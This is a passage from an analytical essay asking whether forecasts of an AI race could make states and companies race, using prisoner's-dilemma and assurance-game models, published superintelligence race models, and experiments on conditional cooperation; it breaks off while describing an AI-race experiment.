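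This proves only that a correct public forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some scholars think the proof rarely applies because real reactions are so unlike the smooth ones it assumes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

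More important for the fatalism objection, several different forecasts can be correct. Suppose there are ten firms. Two always race, two never do, and the other six race only if they expect at least five racers in total. If a trusted forecaster announces that two firms will race, the six hold back and two race. If the forecaster instead announces eight, the six join in and eight race. Either forecast would come true, even though the firms and their preferences are the same.

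The other forecasts are wrong but still affect what firms do. If a forecaster announces that five firms will race, eight do. Eight also race if the forecaster announces that all ten will, and six of those eight race because of the forecast.

Suppose now that eight firms are racing, as the forecaster said they would. The forecaster's perfect record is no evidence of whether the race was inevitable, because a public forecast of two would also have come true. An analyst who made no public forecast, and who knew the firms had been expecting only three racers, would have been right to privately predict two.

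### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The six firms might react the other way if a crowded race would leave too little profit to be worth the risk. They would then hold back if they expected at least five racers and race if they expected fewer. A forecast of eight would produce two racers, and a forecast of two would produce eight. A self-defeating prophecy is a forecast that fails because people believed it and acted to prevent what it foretold. Here every possible forecast fails, because the firms all switch at once and the outcome jumps from eight to two without ever matching the forecast.

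If the firms reacted more gradually, one forecast would come true. Suppose the first of the six drops out when the forecast reaches three, the second at four, and so on until the last drops out at eight. A forecast of eight still leaves only two racers. But a forecast of five makes three of the six drop out, leaving three to race alongside the two that always do, for a total of five. Grunberg (1986) argued more generally in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

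Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect most others to do "trackers". Like Merton's depositors, they can make a forecast come true. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who take one of two roads because they hear the other will be busy. Whether a forecast of a race is dangerous depends on how many of the competitors are trackers.

People who warn of a race usually hope their forecast will defeat itself in a different way, by leading governments or companies to agree on limits. Such an agreement changes the game instead of prompting a different move within it. Merton called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". According to Econlib, twentieth-century warnings of mass starvation from population growth helped spur the advances in farming that have since made it unlikely. The forecast's failure doesn't prove that the warnings had this effect, since farmers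 had plenty of other reasons to want better harvests. As with the bank, we would need to know what would have happened if nobody had said anything.

### What each side has to accept

A critic who says that talk of a race caused the race is also saying that restraint was possible. The competitors must have been in something like the first game or the repeated one, where they would have held back if they had trusted each other more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is committed to this claim because it blames the "arms race" story for "self-fulfilling cycles", in which competitive talk justifies the behaviour that makes everyone less secure. It also argues that technology companies play up these fears to avoid regulation. The two charges are compatible, but they need different evidence. If a company would have raced for profit whatever its rivals did, the story did not cause it to race, though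 it may still have persuaded a government to.

A defender can answer this charge by arguing that the race is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If so, the forecast did no harm by making rivals expect the worst of each other, because they would have raced anyway. But then a developer cannot honestly use the popular excuse "we would stop if they stopped", because it would do better to race on alone. It can say that it would sign a pact binding both sides, since a payoff of 4 is better than 2. If it really would stop if its rival did, it is in an assurance game, and telling everyone that the rival will never stop may do real harm.

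Both sides can also be partly right about the same race. In the ten-firm example, two firms will race whatever anyone says, which supports the defender, but six would not, which supports the critic.

We can't tell who is right by watching the race, because both developers racing is an equilibrium in either game. The same problem arose in a dispute over climate talks, which game theorists usually model as a tragedy of the commons, the many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Ortmann and Veit, in *Theory Roulette*, argue that years of failed negotiations also fit more optimistic models. Since a widely believed model may affect how people behave, they think modelers should consider the harm a model could do as well as how well it fits.

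The two-developer games show why that choice matters. If both developers mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, they race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. If both mistake a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game and trust each other, they hold back and get 4 each, more than they would have got by seeing their situation correctly. But if only one of them makes that second mistake, it holds back alone and gets 0. A hopeful model is therefore safest when both sides accept it, and a government that adopted it alone would risk being the only one to hold back. Published models of AI races use different games. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma, while *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

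### Who is believed, and what talk does to the payoffs

In the first game, the analyst's forecast alone moved both developers from 0.75 to 0.6, but real audiences may ignore a forecast or only partly believe it. In the ten-firm example, every firm expects two racers until a forecaster announces eight. If three of the six undecided firms believe the forecast, five firms race this year. If every firm then expects the same number next year, the other three join and the forecast comes true a year late. If only two believe it, four firms race this year, which is too few to attract the rest, and those two drop out next year.

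A forecast can influence even people who think it is wrong. Kopec (2016), in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, notes that negotiators who reject the tragedy model still have a reason to use it if they think other countries accept it. A developer that dismisses the analyst's announcement may likewise race because it suspects that its rival took the announcement seriously.

People who predict a race also have motives, and listeners may try to allow for them. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study two players who can each be aggressive or peaceful, and an "extremist" who tries to influence them with a public message. When one side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other, as in an assurance game, a hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive and leave them worse off, but a dovish extremist cannot manipulate them.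 If real rivals behave like this, a company or official who wants a race will find it easier to encourage one through public statements than a peacemaker will to discourage it.

The payoffs in the games also stay fixed while people talk. But Kopec suspects that the tragedy model changed what governments wanted as well as what they expected of each other. The model assumes that states always want more economic output, and he thinks states increasingly acted as if this were true while the model was spreading. The timing alone is weak evidence, because governments began relying on economic thinking in general over the same period. Kopec says a proper test would require asking leaders and negotiators whether the model had influenced them.

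A forecast could plausibly change the payoffs in AI, though. If investors hear that the first company to build superintelligence will own the future, they may offer more money to whichever company moves fastest, and the payoff from racing alone may rise from 3 to 5. The forecast would then have turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Before the money arrived, the developers would have stopped racing if each had proof that the other would gladly hold back, but that proof is no longer enough once racing alone has the higher payoff. A warning can also lower the payoff from racing if it persuades customers to avoid untested systems or legislators to fine the companies that release them.

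## Could expectations decide whether states race to build superintelligence?

If the United States and China are in an assurance game, each could race because it expects the other to. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever it expected. Which game they are in depends on how each would rank the possible outcomes: both race, neither does, or one races alone. Nobody has observed these payoffs, because superintelligence hasn't been built, and the published models disagree largely because they assume different ones.

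### The case that racing is best whatever the rival does

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. He also called the idea of an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

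If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, a state that holds back while its rival races loses everything. If inspectors cannot check that the rival is holding back, its promises give little assurance. If the two are nearly level, briefly cutting corners may settle who wins. Someone who accepts all this will think racing is the better choice whether the rival is cautious or reckless.

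People still argue this way. In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Like Steve's excuse on the lake, his objection applies only to stopping alone. Hunter Ash, the writer the forum post responds to, went further in 2026, arguing that even a pact would be feasible only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

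Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalised the worry about close rivals in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Teams differ in capability, meaning how quickly each could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each team decides how much speed to give up for safety, and the team that is then fastest wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every team receives a payoff of zero.

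Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and regard losing as no better than a disaster. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, because a rival with nothing to lose would cut its own precautions to overtake it. If the lead allows a fifth of full precautions, the leader takes that fifth and runs an 80% risk of disaster. This result depends heavily on the assumption that disaster is no worse than losing. A government that thinks extinction is much worse than losing to China might be too frightened to race, a possibility the model's assumption rules out.

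*Some Simple Economics of AGI* derives a prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. It defines each country's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone is always worse off for it. The paper leaves catastrophe out of the payoff on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control is a later one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, tries to show that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter the racers. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both of them whoever caused it. A player who waits is no safer, because the rival deploys instead. The harm from a catastrophe therefore reduces the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the player's choice between them. Tan calls the result a "fatalistic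 equilibrium". Making the catastrophe worse only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as given. The model may explain why a race is hard to stop once it has started, but we can't use it to determine whether the players' expectations started it. Tan also isn't a fatalist about policy, since the same model implies that a large enough private liability for unsafe deployment, or a large enough share of the prize for the loser, would remove the incentive to deploy at a loss.

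### Why the same fears could support restraint

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions that lead states to race, but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to. If superintelligence would let one state overpower a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the builders lost control of such a system, it would threaten them too. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state should therefore prefer that neither builds it.

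Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an assurance game. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description of the game.) If *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, cooperating has an expected payoff of 10*p* and defecting has one of 1 + *p*, so cooperating is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

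However, the low threshold comes from the 10, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which would be just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will then build. If it put the chance that China would build at 5%, it would stop. The technology and the government's aims are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of what China will do differs.

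Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which leaves the dilemma intact. Then they lower racing alone to 3, because coming first may not bring a decisive advantage. A rival slightly behind might be able to defend itself, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre.

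They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing and restraint now tie at 3 against a cautious rival, while racing still wins by 1 to 0 against a racer. A government with the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their size, but the tie is part of that order. The argument needs a further reason to choose restraint, which they look for in deterrence and in forms of cooperation that bring their own benefits.

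They also point out that a state that races may convince its opponent that it must race too, so that the policy of racing becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy". If they are right, the claim that a race is inevitable does more damage when a government acts on it than when someone merely says it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) fits both games into one model. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. Whoever gets to AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is less.

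If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, then *g* is 2. When *c* is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect. In the assurance game the belief threshold is *g*/*c*, so it is 50% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 20. The threshold never reaches zero, because both countries lose the full *c* as soon as either accelerates, and a country certain that its rival is racing cannot avoid that loss by holding back. Tan's cancellation applies here too, but the countries choose before any race has begun, so their expectations matter.

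In a longer version of the model, the countries keep investing and earning something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose *g* exceeds *c* by 1 and each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as each country earns at least 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. So a forecast that AGI is close can undermine restraint, as it could in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

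### One model with four worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing served a state's own interests. Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Their payoffs depend on these quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is zero if the states are level;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and leaves the loser of a safe race with 1 − *W*;
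- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the winner harder to predict.

A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its safety level *s* is 1. A racing state has an *s* of 0.85, meaning that if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both states.

If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is a half when they are level. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. At an uncertainty of 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and e^*B* about 4.5, so a lone racer that starts level wins 82% of the time. If the winner takes all (*W* = 1), each state's payoffs are:

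| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

For example, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning safely. The racer wins the other 82% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so the pausing state bears about a 12% risk of catastrophe.

Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the other state pauses, pausing is the better reply when

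*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If the other state races, pausing is the better reply when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

With the figures above, if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race whatever they expect the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this case Preemption. If a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever they expect, which is Safe Harmony. Between those thresholds the states are in Trust, an assurance game in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The belief threshold there is about 79% when *C* is 2, 48% when it is 3 and 20% when it is 5.

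A single speech can change both *C* and officials' estimate of the chance that China will pause. Suppose officials who had put *C* at 1 hear that superintelligence could kill everyone and that China will build it regardless. The first claim might raise *C* to 3, and they would then pause if they thought China was at least 48% likely to pause too. But if the second claim convinces them that the chance is only 30%, they will still race.

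At an uncertainty of 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68% of the time and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes easier to justify and expectations decide the outcome over a much narrower range. As uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the upper threshold rises without limit, because a state that pauses against a racer no longer has any chance of winning. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether that state races or pauses, as in Tan's model. But the lower threshold rises only to about 2.3, so two states that trusted each other could still pause.

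The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and uncertainty is again 0.1. When *C* is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard has little hope of winning without cutting corners. No value of *C* gives more than one equilibrium, so expectations can't decide the outcome. If the leader's chance is instead 73%, expectations can decide it only when *C* is between about 2.8 and 4.3. Arguments that a race is unavoidable usually cite near-equality between rivals, but in this model near-equality is where expectations can decide the outcome over the widest range of *C*.

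The laggard's temptation has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, which the one-shot model leaves out.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Their model has only two states, whereas a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The 15% risk is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers. The model also treats *C* as known and the same for both states, though real governments would have to guess it and might well disagree.

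Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Their affiliation matters less for the algebra, which anyone can check, than for the paper's closing argument that the perceived cost of losing control is rising and a moratorium may be closer than people assume. The paper supports this argument with open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, which show that people are worried but not that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

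A less obvious limitation is that somebody always wins, because even when both states "pause", one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* allows for a world in which nobody builds one, and measures gains and losses relative to that world. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of doom is enough to produce an assurance game. At a 15% risk, doom only has to be about 5.7 times as bad.

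This is closer to the result of Roussel and colleagues than it looks, because they measure from the loser's position. A government that placed the world without superintelligence halfway between winning and losing would get about 2.3 on their scale, compared with 1.6. The threshold depends on the modelling choices, but both models have a range in which neither state would race if it trusted the other.

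### What players did in simulated races

People have also acted out such races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Races usually developed. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally, and theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. The losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

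Players did agree to slow down, usually after a government stepped in, but they found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. Good endings still almost always required coordination. This pattern resembles an assurance game with a high belief threshold, though a prisoner's dilemma would also produce much of it. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who did not count outcomes systematically. They had also designed the game to resemble a race and to teach players about catastrophic risk, so we cannot infer from it how often real governments would race.

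### What would change the game

Better evidence that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable would raise *C*, and a credible promise to share the benefits would lower *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 in the level case with an uncertainty of 0.1, mutual pausing becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Verification probably matters most, because it affects both what each state expects and what it can gain by cheating.

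Suppose *C* is 1, which puts two level states in a prisoner's dilemma. If both pause, each gets 0.50. A state that cheats by racing while the other pauses gets 0.57, but only 0.275 if the other discovers the cheating at once and races too. A chance of discovery of about one in four is enough to make cheating worth less on average than pausing, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

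Acting at once is hard, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret sprint gets faster, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The leader has to watch more and more closely, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

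In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement is never worth signing. Closer rivals also have less time to react. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that a pause of several years would need cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

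Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could see. They admit this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. States may also refuse inspections that would expose other military secrets. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know more about each other's progress can take greater risks, so an inspector would ideally confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing how far it had got.

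Even where an agreement could work, Gan finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

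## Do people cooperate less when they expect others not to?

In the models, a developer that expects its rival to race often has more reason to race itself. Most people in experiments behave in roughly the same way, cooperating less when they expect others not to cooperate. But a sizeable minority defect whatever they expect, and telling people that others are more cooperative than they thought often barely changes their behaviour.

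Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked Cornell undergraduates what they would do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if they knew for certain what their partner would do. Among students outside economics, 66% said they would cooperate if their partner was going to cooperate, and 12% (5 of 41) said they would if their partner was going to defect.

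In the version Frank and colleagues used, two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Anyone who cared only about the money would defect whatever their partner did, so most of these students must have cared about something else too. Suppose that cheating a cooperator feels as bad to a player as losing *g* dollars, and let *p* be the probability that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* on average, and defecting is worth (3 − *g*)*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 1/*g*. A player with a *g* of 2 has a belief threshold of 1/2, and a player with a *g* below 1 always defects.

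So a game whose dollar payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma can be an assurance game for the people playing it. In that case, what they hear about each other can affect whether they cooperate, although it would make no difference to players who wanted only the money.

### One game with two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots play several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, changing only the game's name. Half of the players were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game" (the pilots heard Hebrew names). According to *Paper* (2012), a blogger's summary of the study, cooperation in the first round was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name. Cooperation fell in later rounds under both names, as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

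Residential assistants who knew the students, and flying instructors who knew the pilots, had predicted who would cooperate. Neither group could tell the cooperators from the defectors. They also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did, by about 15 to 20 points. Observers who attribute a race to the characters of the racers may be making the same mistake.

The word "community" in the game's name might make players want to be generous, or might simply make them expect the other player to be. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) describes how Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two explanations, using a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game".

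When both players chose at the same time, the community name again produced more cooperation. In another version, one player moved first and the other saw the move before replying, so the second player had nothing to guess. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should still have had an effect on the second player, but the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own choice, since she could no longer use the name to predict what the other would do. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that such names change people's beliefs about each other, not their preferences.

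Later experiments make the effect of a game's name look less dependable. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people played a repeated game in which some moved before others, and they contributed *more* when it was called the Wall Street game. That difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about one another. Bernold et al. got mixed results from changing the description of a game in which people contribute to a common fund, though players' beliefs and preferences both predicted how much they gave.

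The evidence linking cooperation to expectations is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to particular words. We can't assume that calling AI development an "arms race" will make everyone who hears it more aggressive. The effect depends on what the phrase leads them to expect, and a few might expect the danger to lead the rivals to negotiate.

### People who give only if others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how each person's cooperation depended on everyone else's. They put 44 Zurich students, none studying economics, into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, so contributing one cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but produced 1.6 for the group. If all four contributed everything, each would end up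 with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

Each student filled in a table with how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so the answers could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

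Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Gächter's (2007) review of such experiments, *Conditional Cooperation*, also found that many people cooperate if they believe others will, while a significant fraction free ride.

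Only four of the 44 participants matched the others' average contribution exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than that average. Fischbacher and colleagues used this to explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly.

Suppose a group contains one free rider and three matchers, who each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round. If the matchers start by giving 12 tokens each, they will give 8 in the next round, then about 5.3, then about 3.6. A gloomy forecast that made them start at 6 would halve what they gave in every round, but their contributions would fall towards zero either way. If a fourth matcher replaced the free rider, the group would stay at whatever level it started from. Starting at 6 instead of 12 would then leave each member 3.6 tokens worse off in every round.

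A pessimist would be right that cooperation in the first group was bound to decay under those rules. The remedy would be to deal with the free rider, perhaps with a fine, since encouraging the other three would only delay the decay. In the second group, encouragement at the start might be enough. Real groups probably lie somewhere in between, because contributions will slowly fall even among four conditional cooperators if each gives slightly less than the others did.

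### Does learning to expect selfishness make people selfish?

Economics students spend years studying a model in which people defect whenever it pays, so comparing them with other students is a rough test of whether people cooperate less after repeatedly hearing that others are selfish. Frank and colleagues had students meet in groups of three and then choose privately, for real money, whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules on how groups could talk beforehand, the gap was about 17 percentage points.

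It almost disappeared in groups whose members could promise to cooperate, where economics majors defected 28.6% of the time and the others 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises. Without promises, the rates were 71.8% and 47.3%. (Communication has also helped people in experiments on shared resources.)

Another explanation is that selfish students choose economics. Among first- and second-year students who could not make promises, the defection rate was 73.7% for economics majors and 53.7% for other students. Among third- and fourth-years, the rates were 70.0% and 40.2%. The gap in the first two years was two-thirds as large as the later one, which favours this explanation, although those students had already taken some economics. The later gap was wider because the other students cooperated more, while economics majors defected at about the same rate. Frank and colleagues thought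 that training might be keeping economics majors from becoming more cooperative. But they compared students at different stages rather than following the same students through their degrees.

"Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?" (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) followed three first-year classes over a single term. In September and again in December, students said whether they would report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they thought other people would. Answers became more cynical in an economics class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma than in one taught by a specialist in the economy of Maoist China, and the shift was smaller still in an astronomy class. Tracking changes over the term comes closer to testing the effect of the teaching than a single survey would, but the students had picked their own courses and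 the questions were hypothetical.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that economics students sound less cooperative and play games less cooperatively, but argued that their real-life behavior is what matters. They concluded that economics students were, if anything, more cooperative than others in real life. Frey and Meier (2003) pointed out that the earlier findings conflicted, and that one bargaining experiment had led its researchers to conclude that economists are "born, not made".

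The psychologist Adam Grant cites Israeli evidence that does suggest economics training has an effect. New economics students there valued helpfulness and honesty as much as students of other social subjects did, but third-year economics students valued them less. This doesn't rule out selection, since the less selfish students may have dropped out before their third year.

If training does make people less cooperative, lower expectations are probably only part of the reason. In the Cornell questionnaire, 58% of economics students said they would defect on a partner they *knew* would cooperate, compared with 34% of the other students. Fear of being cheated can't explain that difference. Similarly, a company's staff who are told that competition is inescapable might come to believe that sensible people race, and could then race even if they were sure their rivals would hold back.

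### What people think their neighbours would pay

Outside the laboratory, people often expect less cooperation than others say they are willing to give. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones. These countries hold 92% of the world's population and produce 96% of its greenhouse gas emissions (University of Bonn, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action*, 2024). Interviewers asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would say yes.

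Our World in Data reports that 69% said they would give the money, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. If many people are conditional cooperators, the world may be doing less about climate change than it would if people knew each other's views.

People may also be overstating their willingness to pay. They can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so 43% could be nearer to the share who would actually pay. An earlier American study partly answers this objection. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked 8,000 adults to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of some participants selected at random. People underestimated each other's donations as well as each other's opinions.

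The second wave of that study, with 6,000 people, tested the effect of telling people what other Americans think and do about global warming. Seventy-nine per cent of Americans thought that people should try to fight it, but the average guess was 61%. People who learned the true figure gave $16 (6.3%) more than those who did not. People who learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 more. Both messages also raised support for climate policies. Expectations about others therefore seem to affect cooperation, but correcting a large mistake about them had a modest effect.

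Two other studies found even smaller effects. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, told people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believed that humans were changing the climate. At best, this made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion. That may be because an official or a neighbour can believe in climate change and still do nothing about it, so people learn little about how others will behave.

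In Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues' *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Germans saw real polls showing wide support for climate policies. Two weeks later, they still had a more accurate idea of public opinion, but their own attitudes and intentions had barely changed. Support in Germany was already high, which left less room for it to rise.

Barnfield and colleagues also describe an American experiment by Bolsen and colleagues (2014) that comes closer to the discouragement claim. Some participants were told, falsely, that only a small minority of Americans believed in human-caused climate change and would consider steps such as driving smaller cars or supporting a carbon tax. They became less confident that action would help and less willing to act. Telling people that a majority would take such steps often had no effect. One experiment is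 weak evidence that this asymmetry is general, but if it is, a gloomy claim about other people can do harm that a later correction does not undo.

### Would companies and governments behave like this?

Most players in these games had only a few dollars at stake, but cooperation does not seem to disappear with larger sums. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, studied contestants on an American game show who each chose "friend" or "foe". Almost half chose "friend", and contestants behaved much the same with over $10,000 at stake as with $200.

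In *A Public Dilemma*, a study of large-stakes play on television, 40% of players cooperated. A player's own promise was a good predictor of whether that player would cooperate, but the opponent's promise made no difference. This suggests that promises may have worked in the Cornell study because students felt bound by their own word, rather than because they trusted each other. If so, a summit where two leaders publicly promise restraint might help even if neither believes the other.

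Findings about motives are harder to apply to institutions. Conditional cooperators in the laboratory give up money, apparently because they care about fairness or dislike exploiting people. A company's board or a defence ministry may feel little guilt about overtaking a rival, so *g* in the earlier calculation would be close to zero. An AI race among such actors is an assurance game only if the material payoffs make it one, for instance because each fears what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to it. We can't learn from experiments with students whether the payoffs are like that.

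The effect of a name also depends on how much the players know about each other. A student who knows nothing about a partner will take a hint from the name of the game. Governments have advisers and spies, so they should be harder to sway with a phrase, though the spies may know little about a secret project, and advisers who have all read the same forecasts may all make the same mistake. In the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, the name stopped mattering once one player could see what the other had done. By analogy, talk of a race should have the most influence where rivals cannot observe each other's work, and inspections would reduce the harm it does as well as making cheating harder.

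The players in these games also did not have to persuade a legislature. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, where people from the industry often suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause it were unfeasible, despite knowing that various experts wanted a pause. The study attributes his conclusion to a belief that the technology is inevitable. He may equally have been thinking about how many votes a pause would get, and the hearing transcripts don't show which it was.

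### Experiments about AI itself

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback that would wipe out their winnings.

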